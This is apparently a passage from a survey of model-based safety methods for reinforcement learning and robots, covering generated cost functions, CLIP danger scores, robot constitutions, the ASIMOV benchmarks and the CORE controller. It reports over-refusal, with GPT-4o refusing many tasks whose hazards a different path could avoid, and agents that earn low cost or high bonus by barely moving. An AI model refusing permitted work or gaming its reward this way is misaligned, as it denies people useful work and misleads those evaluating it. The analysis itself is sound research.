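Repeated tests on data lowered the average cost with FISOR from 1.45 for the language model's first attempt to 0.60 with up to ten revisions. Among the language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as o4-mini, while DeepSeek R1 led to less safe agents.

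Another advantage of code over embeddings is that a person can read it. Anyone who knows what the radar numbers mean can see that version 2 keeps the robot 0.60 metres from hazards, and can object to that distance. *The End of Reward Engineering* recommends human approval for generated rewards in safety-critical uses, along with checks by a second language model or a formal verifier.

### What a person still has to supply

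None of these methods requires the designer to write a complete cost function, but each requires somebody to provide similar information in another form. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, move furthest from written rules by inferring the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, such as a game in which the player drinks poison and dies. So far they have tested this framework only in a small text-based navigation task.

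| Method | Who or what names the hazard | Other help from people |
|---|---|---|
| TTCT | The rule | A program that finds which rules each recorded run broke |
| SMALL | The rule | A program that describes each agent's surroundings, and groups of similar and different rules for fine-tuning |
| PROCO | The rule, including any distances or speeds | An explanation of the observation, up to 100 unsafe examples and a target for false alarms |
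| TraCeS | Labels on whole runs | Someone or something to judge the runs |
| Chua and colleagues | Examples of bad behaviour | Examples of good behaviour |

TTCT needs the most preparation but is the only one of the three rule-based methods here that handles the condition "after you drink wine". PROCO's functions take one observation at a time, so they could apply that condition only if the observation recorded earlier drinks. PROCO is probably the easiest to adapt, since a new rule about something the sensors already detect needs only a new prompt and some examples to check the result.

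In all three, the language model works on hazards that the rule already describes. The instruction to be conservative enlarges a known hazard from 0.30 to 0.45 metres but does nothing about one that the rule leaves out. In the box-pushing task, the function ignores the box's own radar readings because the rule doesn't mention the box. Ignoring the box is correct, but the function would also ignore a child if the radar could detect one and the rule didn't mention children.

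Xue and colleagues could test for background knowledge by leaving the rule out of the prompt and explaining only that some of the numbers are distances to a child, a cushion and a wall. They could then check whether the function still keeps the robot well away from the child.

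## Image and text models as danger signals during training, 2023 to 2026

The language-based cost predictors of Lou and colleagues, and the predictors that followed, needed programmers to turn the agent's surroundings into sentences or labelled sensor readings. CLIP could remove that step because it can compare a simulator's image of the scene directly with a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The cosine similarity between the image and the sentence then serves as a danger score.

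The score might also warn of a crash before it happens. In most driving simulators the cost stays at 0 until the car hits something, but a person watching the screen can often see the crash coming.

### From a kneeling robot to a moving car

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as an agent's entire reward:

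R(s) = cos(embedding of the image of state s, embedding of the sentence)

Training changed the agent's network but not CLIP's. Given the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated humanoid learned to kneel. It mastered five of the eight poses tested, though only with the largest public version of CLIP, and it never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, the agent failed until the scene had realistic textures. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a similar use of an unmodified CLIP to train one agent on thousands of goals stated in language.

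A caption can describe a pose quite precisely, but "drive safely" doesn't describe any particular picture. In *LORD* (2024), the reward instead rises as the frame looks less like a collision. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, combined a good outcome with a bad one:

R = ½ cos(frame, "the road is clear with no car accidents") − ½ cos(frame, "two cars have collided with each other on the road")

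VLM-RL uses R to set a target speed. It limits R to between −0.03 and 0, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the result by the car's maximum speed. If the two similarities are 0.20 and 0.22, R is −0.01 and the target is two thirds of the maximum. If the second similarity rises to 0.25, the target drops to one sixth. The rest of the reward comes from ordinary vehicle data, such as the car's actual speed and its position in the lane.

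Huang and colleagues compared several rewards in the driving simulator CARLA. These are results from the end of training:

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Distance per episode (m) | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions only | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.3% | 14,009 |
| LORD | 0.08 | 4.9 | 9.5% | 2,904 |
| LORD plus a speed reward | 18.1 | 817 | 92% | 5.4 |
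| VLM-RL | 17.4 | 1,780 | 68% | 2.5 |

The share of episodes with a collision is a poor measure of safety on its own, because the car with the lowest share moved only 20 centimetres. VLM-RL's car crashed in most episodes, but it drove more than twice as far as the car with the speed reward and had fewer than half as many collisions per kilometre.

### How VLM-Safe-RL uses CLIP

VLM-RL has no cost budget, so a large enough reward could still make up for a crash. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added CLIP to PPO-Lagrangian, which does have a cost budget, and called the combination VLM-Safe-RL.

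It uses four safe sentences and four danger sentences for each simulator. In MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, the danger sentences describe a car that is about to crash into another vehicle, too close to one, veering out of its lane or drifting off the road. The safe sentences describe a car that is centred in its lane, making progress, keeping its distance or following the road markings. If u⁺ is a frame's average similarity to the safe sentences and u⁻ its average similarity to the danger sentences, the two scores are

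r(CLIP) = (u⁺ + 1) / 2 and c(CLIP) = (u⁻ + 1) / 2

The safe score adds a bonus to the task reward r at each step:

r′ = r + 0.1 · κ · r(CLIP)

Here κ is the *confidence gate*, which shrinks the bonus when CLIP hardly separates the two groups of sentences:

κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|, where m = u⁺ − u⁻ and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The gate keeps about a quarter of the bonus when the margin m is 0.005, and 91% when it is either 0.03 or −0.03, since the formula uses the absolute value of m. The gate therefore depends on how far apart CLIP scores the two groups of sentences, not on which group scores higher. Ignoring the sign made little difference in practice, because the safe sentences scored higher in all 2,400 frames that Tetteh and Fleming sampled from recorded drives. On MetaDrive's hardest level, the median gate was between 0.90 and 0.98.

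The danger score enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier λ. Standard PPO-Lagrangian bases this update only on the gap between the average episode cost C(π) and the budget d, while VLM-Safe-RL uses

g = (C(π) − d) + η (c̄ − τ)

where c̄ is the average danger score over an epoch, a training round of 20,000 steps. The budget d is 25, η is 0.01 and τ is 0.5. The true cost of a collision stays exactly as the simulator defines it.

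### Safer in heavy traffic, worse in light traffic

Tetteh and Fleming compared the method with PPO-Lagrangian on three levels of MetaDrive. The traffic gets denser from Easy to Hard, and the map grows from three road sections to seven. They also used a Bullet Safety-Gym task in which a car must reach a goal among puddles and a moving box. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the budget.

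| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes, with CLIP | 95% interval for the change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

With CLIP, catastrophes fell by more than a third on Hard, and CLIP did better in nine of the ten matched pairs of runs. On Easy, catastrophes more than doubled, and PPO-Lagrangian did better in all three pairs. The reason for this difference is unknown. Because traffic and map size change together, the results don't show that dense traffic alone makes CLIP helpful.

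The results also vary widely between sets of runs. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of MetaDrive agents to test a recalibrated gate, but the recalibration never took effect, so they had accidentally repeated the experiment. The second set had catastrophe rates of 25.2% on Easy, 21.2% on Medium and 27.6% on Hard. The two sets differ by 8.2 points on Hard, where the reported improvement was 12.2. Pooling all 15 CLIP runs on Hard gives a rate of about 22%, which is still below 31.6% but a smaller improvement than reported. Pooling the Easy runs gives 28%, still twice the rate without CLIP.

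### Low cost from inactivity

A car that hardly moves has few collisions. On MetaDrive Hard, 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had zero cost and a return (total reward) below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Most of these episodes came from two of the ten training runs.

When episodes with passive cars are left out, the catastrophe rate is about 27% with CLIP and 33% without, so the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6. This suggests that passive cars could account for roughly half of the improvement. It isn't a fair comparison of driving skill, though, because some of the omitted cars may have been driving cautiously on a difficult road.

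The average return on Hard improved from −653 to −468, but this does not rule out inactivity. Return and cost were almost perfectly correlated across the MetaDrive runs, so the better return mostly reflects fewer collisions. A parked car would presumably score about zero, which is higher than both averages.

The problem was worse on FormulaOne, a simulated racetrack that Tetteh and Fleming used to study the method's parts. The track has seven goals in sequence, and no car reached the first in 1,000 test episodes. Cars that travelled farther generally had higher costs. Whether CLIP had the lower catastrophe rate also depended on the baseline. Its rate was 8.0%, compared with 18.3% for one PPO-Lagrangian baseline and 2.5% for another whose settings matched more closely.

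The bonus can also make a passive car look successful during training. With CLIP, the cars on the hardest racetrack level had an average training return of 31.8, but nearly all of it came from the bonus for looking safe. When the researchers tested the cars without the bonus, the average return was 0.06.

### Did the meaning of the sentences matter?

The danger sentences had almost no influence through the multiplier. With an average cost of 40 and a typical average danger score of 0.62, g is 15.0012 instead of 15. Tetteh and Fleming replayed the recorded updates from 189 training runs without the extra term, and λ never changed by more than 0.00036. The gated bonus is therefore the main difference between the two agents on MetaDrive.

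The wording of the bonus didn't seem to matter much either. The catastrophe rate on Hard was 19.4% with the eight detailed sentences and 22.2% with just two, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation". A third set gave 20.4%. All three sets did worse than PPO-Lagrangian on Easy.

This could mean that CLIP recognises safe driving however people describe it, or that the bonus adds nearly the same amount at every step. A constant bonus would reward a car for taking longer to arrive if reaching the destination ends the episode. A control with irrelevant sentences, such as "a bowl of fruit", would help distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues ran a similar control by replacing a rule's embedding with random numbers, but the MetaDrive experiments have no equivalent.

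### Testing for a warning before the crash

To test whether CLIP's scores predict collisions, Tetteh and Fleming recorded 180 racetrack episodes from each of two agents, one trained with CLIP and one without. They marked every step that fell within a set number of steps before a collision, using six limits from 1 to 40 steps (1.6 seconds). They then measured how often a random marked step had a higher score than a random unmarked one. A useful danger score should give a result well above 0.5, the result expected from guessing.

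The safe score, the danger score, the margin and the gate, tested in raw form and adjusted for differences between episodes, gave 96 results, all between 0.149 and 0.497. None of the signals rose before a collision. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614.

A result far below 0.5 can still be informative, since a falling score could serve as the warning. But some of the effect came from differences between episodes. After the adjustment, the reversed gate reached at most 0.581 at 20 or 40 steps, short of the 0.60 that the researchers required as evidence of anticipation. A danger score that falls as danger approaches is also very unlikely to work because of what its sentences mean. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, the same two researchers traced a similar fall mostly to frames that no longer looked like a racetrack.

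The danger score also barely varied, averaging 0.626 with a standard deviation of 0.0065 over nearly 180,000 steps. It never dropped below 0.594, so even the safest-looking frame exceeded the threshold τ of 0.5 and raised λ very slightly.

### Why an average can't give a warning

A better score wouldn't have helped if it were used in the same way. Suppose one detector flags the five steps before every crash and another flags the five steps after. Only the first gives a warning, but both have the same average over the epoch, so both change λ by the same amount.

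Even a perfect crash detector would add little, because its average would largely repeat what the cost already measures. If training settles where g is zero, the extra term simply changes the budget to

d + η (τ − c̄)

With the racetrack values, the budget falls from 25 to about 24.999. A larger η would tighten it further, but a designer could do the same by choosing a smaller budget. To use the timing, the algorithm would need the danger score at each step, for example as part of that step's cost.

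In June, three months before the study that found no anticipation, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported that CLIP detected danger before collisions and reduced catastrophes on MetaDrive Medium from 41% to 26%. Part of its evidence was a single recorded drive in which the danger score rose several steps before the cost did.

For the September study, they trained more agents, fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for every test episode, and the improvement on Medium disappeared. They also found that the supposedly new test roads came from the training pool. The pool had 10,000 scenarios, numbered from 0, and the simulator divided each test number by 10,000 and used the remainder, so test number 10,005 loaded scenario 5.

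### What this means for stronger models

The September results are good evidence against the idea that a small frozen CLIP can warn of crashes when given a sentence about an approaching crash. They don't rule out that a stronger VLM could do so, or that CLIP could in other environments, since nobody ran the anticipation test on MetaDrive.

VLM-Safe-RL uses ViT-B/32, the smallest of the four CLIP versions that Huang and colleagues had tried in CARLA. In one recorded side collision, ViT-B/32's combined score stayed near −0.02, while the largest version's dropped to −0.14. That drop came during the collision, so it isn't evidence of a warning. But in a separate rear-end collision, similarity to the description of the bad outcome rose as the car approached the one in front. Larger versions didn't always lead to better driving. The second-largest led to the fewest collisions, but the car moved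 at only about 2 km/h.

Tetteh and Fleming also tried two larger models on the racetrack, a bigger CLIP and Qwen2-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. Neither lowered the average cost. But Tetteh and Fleming used different settings for these models than for the small CLIP, and they didn't repeat the anticipation test with them. No car completed any part of the track.

A more basic limitation is that a single frame doesn't show speed. A car parked a metre from a barrier can look like one that is about to hit it. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, argue that comparing single frames with fixed sentences can't capture risks that develop over time. Their method keeps CLIP for routine scoring and adds a larger VLM that reads several consecutive frames whenever a detector finds something safety-critical, such as a pedestrian. The larger model's description of the risk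 then contributes to the reward. Each answer takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, which is far too long for steering a car, so the method uses the VLMs only during training. The average collision speed was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest earlier VLM method.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) describes another way to anticipate danger, which combines a VLM's safety signals with a world model, a network that predicts what could happen next. In principle, the VLM then only has to recognise danger in a predicted scene, and the world model predicts when that scene could occur.

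### Hazards outside the sentences

VLM-Safe-RL used sentences describing crashes, but it also kept the simulator's true collision cost for both agents. Collisions were therefore a labelled hazard throughout, and even a clear success would have shown only that CLIP helps an agent avoid something it is already penalised for.

Huang and colleagues came closer to removing the label by dropping the explicit collision penalty in one test of DriveVLM-RL. The car still had a low collision rate and hit pedestrians and other vulnerable road users less often than any competing method did. The setting's name, "no-reward-after-collision", suggests that the car still lost its future rewards when it crashed. The designers had also decided what kind of danger to look for, because they used the VLMs specifically to assess traffic risk.

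The combined score in VLM-RL can miss a danger that the sentences leave out. In one example, as a car drifted off the road, its frames became less similar to the descriptions of both a clear road and a collision, so the score stayed roughly flat. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their sentences, which were mainly about collisions. Only the hand-written part of the reward, which checks the car's position in its lane, could penalise the car for leaving the road.

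## Robots that infer hazards from what they see, 2023 to 2026

VLM-RL's designers had to choose in advance which dangers to describe. Several groups have since used models to infer hazards from the scene for robots in homes, hospitals and warehouses. Most of these systems check the robot's task or correct its movements while it works, without retraining it.

Suppose somebody asks a robot arm to move a cup of water to the far side of a laptop, and the shortest path passes over the keyboard. A collision-avoidance program would allow that path because the cup touches nothing along it. To avoid a spill on the laptop, the robot needs to know that water damages electronics, and something has to turn that knowledge into a region of space the cup mustn't enter.

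### Rules that a program can check

Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what happens over time. In linear temporal logic, G means "always", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not", so a rule for the cup might be

G(carrying water → ¬ above laptop)

A program can check each step of a plan against this formula. The notation also handles rules about past events. HazardWorld's "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", which took a sum of paired conditions to write as a cost, becomes

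¬ lava W water

W means "weak until". The agent must stay off the lava until it reaches water, or for the whole run if it never does. A related notation, signal temporal logic, covers continuous measurements such as speed and distance.

A language model can translate an English sentence into a formula, so the robot's owner doesn't need to learn the notation. But the checker enforces the formula even if the translation is wrong. If the model translated "Don't carry water over the laptop" as G(¬ above laptop), which means "never be above the laptop", the checker would also stop the arm from reaching across the laptop with a dry cloth.

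Someone also has to connect the phrase "above laptop" to the robot's sensor data. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) note in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* that many such planners receive the relevant context in advance, from a user's instructions or a ready-made model of the scene. The laptop hazard is then described to the robot, as the lava was to the agent in HazardWorld.

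### Constitutions written from imagined accidents

Another approach leaves the rules in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) say in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a designer can now put the rules in a VLM's prompt and ask the model whether an instruction breaks them. They offer this as an answer to roboticists who, when asked in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's Three Laws into robots, objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

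Such a list of rules is called a robot constitution. Google DeepMind's AutoRT (2024) gave one to a language model that controlled robots and criticised its own proposals. People wrote that constitution by hand. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, consider this approach too limited to cover the many rare ways things go wrong.

One method has models write the rules instead. A vision-language model (VLM) is given an ordinary photograph of a home or office and suggests a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator then makes the change. The VLM invents several situations for the new picture, writes good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones. A picture with an added chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

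In a further step, called auto-amending, a language model looks for cases where a rule gives a bad result and then revises the rule. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because the surgery involves cutting a person. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of judgements that match human labels. These are results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

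| Constitution | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that reverses good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best of the 339 constitutions the researchers compared averaged 84.3%, almost 26 points above the model with no constitution. Most of that lead comes from the reversed prompt, which tells the model to treat bad as good but still obey its constitution if it has one. A model without a constitution is left with only the instruction to treat bad as good. With the ordinary prompt the lead is only 4 points, and some of that may be luck, since this constitution was picked for having the highest average. The constitution is also about 300,000 characters long.

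A small gain is to be expected, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also helped generate the rules. They can prompt the model to use knowledge it already has, but they add little to it. Sermanet and colleagues also favor writing the rules down because people can read and edit them, and because a smaller model that lacks the knowledge can still use them.

A model can also apply written rules too literally. In a live test over a video call, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of its rule protecting fragile items.

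### Recognising an injury before it happens

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. Two of its three parts come from hospital injury reports, such as one about a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Language and image models turned the reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and five people answered the safety questions about each.

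On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios. With videos, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 lower for Claude Opus 4.1. The best model correctly judged whether a proposed action would make an injury more or less likely only 74% of the time.

The written scenarios make unlabelled hazards easier to identify than they would be for a robot at work. The model isn't told what the danger is, but it is told that an injury is possible and given four kinds to choose from. A robot carrying water past a laptop has to recognise the risk of electrical damage without a prompt or a list of options.

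The third part has 164 images. Each comes with a stated limit on the robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and a request to point at suitable objects. The text describes the hazard, but the model still has to judge weight or shape from the picture. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Newer models follow safety instructions much better. On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to another model. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the company's figures:

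| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The newest ASIMOV benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is separate from these. It tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces the benchmark but gives no scores for it.

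In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### CORE turns a judgement into a region

Ravichandran and colleagues built CORE (Contextual Safety Reasoning and Enforcement) to steer mobile robots around dangers, which a yes-or-no judgement about whether to stop a task can't do. The robot starts without a map or a list of hazards, and its only safety instruction is general, such as to behave safely in context or to follow the social norms of pedestrians.

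A VLM looks at the camera image and writes *predicates*, each of which combines a type of object with one of four spatial operators.

| Operator | Region it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ON | A surface | ON(floor) is safe |
| NEAR | An object that the robot could hit | NEAR(desk) is unsafe |
| AROUND | An object and a margin around it | AROUND(wet floor sign) is unsafe |
| BETWEEN | The space between several objects | BETWEEN(traffic cones) is unsafe |

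A segmentation model, which finds the pixels that belong to a named object, then locates the floor, the desk and the sign. For AROUND, the program expands the sign's outline by a fixed number of pixels. It combines the safe areas and removes the unsafe ones.

The VLM therefore classifies the area around the sign as dangerous, but does not determine how far the danger extends. Because the margin is a fixed number of pixels, it covers more ground when the sign is farther away. The margin is more than twice as wide at 7 metres, the farthest distance CORE uses, as at 3 metres, the nearest.

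A depth camera places the pixels on a grid of squares 20 centimetres wide. Each square keeps a count of safe and unsafe observations, and CORE treats it as safe if

safe observations / all observations ≥ 0.5

This prevents one mistaken image from closing a corridor, but it could also delay a correction. If the VLM overlooks the sign in five images and then recognises it in three, and each image adds the same number of observations, the squares around the sign are still marked safe in 5/8 of the observations and the robot may enter.

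### How a barrier function limits movement

CORE now has a safe region, and it has to keep the robot inside with as little interference as possible. It uses a *control barrier function*, written h(x), which is positive when the robot's position x is safe and negative when it isn't. In CORE, h is the distance to the edge of the safe region. The controller allows only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

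The left side is the rate at which the distance changes. With α at 0.25 per second, as in the experiments, the distance can shrink by at most a quarter of its current value per second. A robot 1 metre from the edge can approach it at up to 0.25 metres per second, and a robot 0.4 metres away at up to 0.10. At the edge, the permitted approach speed is zero.

Suppose the robot is 0.4 metres from a straight edge, and its planner outputs a velocity of 0.30 metres per second towards the edge and 0.15 along it. The controller picks the closest permitted velocity, which is 0.10 towards the edge and 0.15 along it. If the robot were 2 metres away, the controller wouldn't change the planner's velocity.

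### CORE in simulation and on a robot dog

Ravichandran and colleagues designed 12 tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area. In six, the planned route would take the robot somewhere unsafe, such as past a line of cones, close to a working forklift or across the grass beside a pavement. In the other six, the route is safe and CORE should not change it. They ran each task five times.

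| Where the rules came from | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe behaviour prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules, supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| A language model that never saw the site | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| None, only obstacle avoidance | 100% | 0% |

The third row shows that background knowledge about hazards wasn't enough without grounding in the observed scene. The language model in that row received the same explanation of safety as CORE's VLM but had to write its rules before the robot set off. It produced generic rules, such as avoiding any "hazard indicator", which helped only in obvious cases.

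In laboratory tests on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. Two of the failures were in safe tasks and two were in unsafe ones. Most came from misplaced or undetected objects. Obstacle avoidance alone again prevented none of the unsafe behaviour.

The choice of VLM affected both accuracy and speed. On 100 images from the experiments, Gemma 3 27B, the open model that CORE uses, identified 85% of unsafe regions and took about 4 seconds per image. Qwen3-VL 30B identified 73% and took nearly 27 seconds. Without having to explain its reasoning, Gemma was less accurate on safe regions, falling from 91% to 61%.

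These are some of the best results so far for hazards that nobody labelled. CORE receives no cost signal and no sentence about forklifts or cones, but its designers gave the VLM five general categories to look for, including hazard indicators, places where people would object to a robot, and barriers made of separate objects. The tests closely match these categories, so they don't show how CORE would handle other kinds of danger.

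### What the controller guarantees

The barrier function comes with a proof that a robot starting in the safe region will stay there. The proof assumes that the robot moves as its mathematical model predicts, and that a new image never marks the robot's current position as unsafe. It also takes the safe region as given, so it doesn't show that the region excludes every real danger.

In one simulated hospital trial, a wet floor sign was visible in the camera image, but the VLM listed only a bin and a table as obstacles and wrote that there were no hazards. The region given to the controller included the wet floor, so the robot could have crossed it without leaving that region. CORE had three failures in the 60 simulated trials, all caused by a wrong judgement about the scene or a wrongly placed object rather than by the controller letting the robot leave its region.

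Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys should be safe, even allowing for missed hazards. The guarantee relies on a robot having several chances to notice a danger as it approaches. If the VLM missed an unsafe region 15% of the time and each look were independent, it would miss the region on three looks in a row only 0.3% of the time.

Repeated looks at the same object aren't independent, because a VLM that fails to recognise a sign in one image will often fail in the next. The researchers therefore use a cautious estimate of how often the VLM detects hazards, and set aside a third of the permitted 10% risk for scenes where even this estimate is too optimistic. The guarantee no longer holds if such scenes make up more than about 3.3% of those the robot meets. The researchers based the estimate on the 100 images from their own experiments, so such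 scenes could easily exceed that share in a kitchen full of unfamiliar hazards.

Ravichandran and colleagues may also underestimate how long each look takes. They assume about 3 seconds, which allows three looks in the roughly 11.4 seconds the robot needs to cover 4 metres at its top speed of 0.35 metres per second. But the VLM's measured time averaged 4.37 seconds, which allows only two looks. With two independent looks, the 0.3% in the example above would be about 2.3%.

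### A cup, a laptop and a pillar of air

CORE's rules limit where the robot itself may go, and they don't depend on the task. A rule might keep the robot away from a laptop, but it would be the same whether the robot was carrying water or a dry sponge. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* and offer an alternative for robot arms that treats a hazard as a relation between two objects.

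Their VLM receives the instruction and one image of the scene. It first decides whether to refuse the task. No choice of path makes it safe to put a metal cup in a microwave, so the robot should refuse. A cup of water next to a laptop is different, because the arm can carry it round the side. For tasks like this, the VLM lists each hazard in a fixed form:

(cup, laptop, spill hazard, avoid above)

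The last entry comes from a list of five relations: above, below, inside, between and collision. The hazard of a lit candle under a curtain would take the same form, with "avoid below" as the relation.

A segmentation model finds the laptop and a depth camera gives its shape in three dimensions. For "avoid above", the program extends that shape upwards into a pillar. It divides the space into small cubes, counts the hazard points in each and smooths the counts, which gives a density ρ at every position x. A formula converts the density into a number that the controller can use:

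Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ

Here ρ_ref is the density at the surface of the hazardous region, and κ controls how far the region's influence extends. Γ is 1 at the surface, more than 1 outside and less than 1 inside. When κ is 1, a position with half the reference density has a Γ of about 1.69, and one with twice the reference density has a Γ of about 0.31.

The program draws a box around the cup and calculates Γ at the box's corners, face centres and middle. It uses the lowest value, so the cup counts as over the laptop even if only its handle is. An existing method called obstacle modulation, which is not a barrier function, then bends the arm's path around the pillar.

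All of this relies on one image taken before the arm moves. If somebody moved the laptop partway through, the arm would keep avoiding the laptop's old position.

### Refusing, avoiding and leaving alone

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues tested refusals in nine simulated scenes. Three called for refusal, three had hazards that a different path could avoid, and three had no hazard. They used GPT-4o, a fairly old model, because it was cheap and worked well with their method.

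| What GPT-4o received | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals, avoidable hazard | Wrong refusals, no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96 of 96 | 63 of 93 | 42 of 90 |
| Task and image | 96 of 96 | 78 of 93 | 49 of 90 |
| Task, written description and fixed list of functions | 96 of 96 | 24 of 93 | 30 of 90 |
| Task, image and fixed list of functions | 96 of 96 | 0 of 93 | 0 of 90 |

Every version refused all the tasks it should have refused, so the versions differed only in how often they refused safe tasks. Without the fixed functions, GPT-4o refused most tasks with avoidable hazards, even when it had the image. It apparently identified the danger of water near a laptop but had no way to accept the task on the condition that the robot go around the laptop.

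The arm then carried out the tasks that had avoidable hazards, with three runs in each of ten arrangements per scene. A run counts as a safe success if the arm finishes the task without moving the object through the hazardous region.

| Task | Obstacle avoidance only | VLM without the image | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cup next to the laptop | 10% | 46.7% | 60% |
| Open a drawer near a plant | 0% | 0% | 80% |
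| Move a raw steak to a cutting board | 0% | 0% | 57.6% |

The paper reports an overall success rate of 81.4% for the full method, but that includes scenes with no hazard, where nearly every run succeeded. The average for the three hazardous tasks is about 66%. With the cup, the arm failed to finish in 30% of runs, and in another 10% it finished but passed over the laptop on the way.

On a real Panda arm, the full method moved the cup safely in all five runs, while obstacle avoidance did so in one of five. With the steak, the full method succeeded in four of five runs and obstacle avoidance in one of five. The robot also refused every time to put a fork on a toaster. The differences between the two methods are large, but five runs per task are too few to estimate how often a rare failure would occur.

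Newer models recognise more hazards, but the format also affects how many they miss. With the fixed functions, GPT-6 missed 3.8% of hazards, while GPT-4o missed 7.5% and cost less than a quarter as much. Gemini Robotics ER 2 missed 13.2% with an ordinary prompt but 41.5% with the functions. The functions raised the miss rate for four of the seven models tested, so a system that works well with one model may need redesigning for another.

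### When a person states the rule

In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), the robot relies on a person to name the hazard. The user might tell a mobile robot carrying a cup, "Keep the water half a metre away from the laptop." GPT-4o converts the sentence into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance and any speed limits. Two segmentation models locate the laptop, and the program marks everything within half a metre of it as forbidden.

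The form has no field for what the robot is carrying, so the robot would probably still stay away from the laptop after putting the cup down, unless somebody withdrew the rule.

The controller simulates about 50 possible sequences of movements and scores each by the point where the robot comes closest to breaking a rule. If the planned movement keeps a sufficient margin, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the controller switches to the safest sequence it found. Because the controller simulates only a short way ahead and tries only a sample of movements, Feng and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee that the robot will always have a safe next move, but they argue that a slow robot can nearly always stop in time.

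Unlike CORE, this design can express speed limits. CORE's four operators can't express a rule such as "move slowly near the sofa" because the rule doesn't forbid any place.

Feng and colleagues tested the system in 12 simulated environments, with five runs per instruction.

| Type of rule | Rule obeyed, obstacle avoidance only | Rule obeyed, full method |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object or area | 25% | 100% |
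| Don't go underneath something | 80% | 100% |
| Keep a certain distance | 0% | 100% |
| Move slowly near something | 17% | 93% |
| Vague warnings | 0% | 100% |

One of the vague warnings, "Fruits can fall from the trees", describes a danger but gives no instruction, so GPT-4o had to infer a rule from general knowledge about falling fruit. The robot obeyed the inferred rules in all ten runs with vague warnings but ran out of time in four of them, partly because it marked too much of the scene as forbidden.

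A real TurtleBot in a cluttered office received the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk". It took a shortcut under the desk when it used only obstacle avoidance, but went around the desk when it used the full method. This test matters because the simulations assumed perfect sensors, but it covers only one instruction.

The three systems divide the work between people and models differently:

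| System | Who names the danger to the laptop | What the robot avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user | The area within the stated distance of the laptop |
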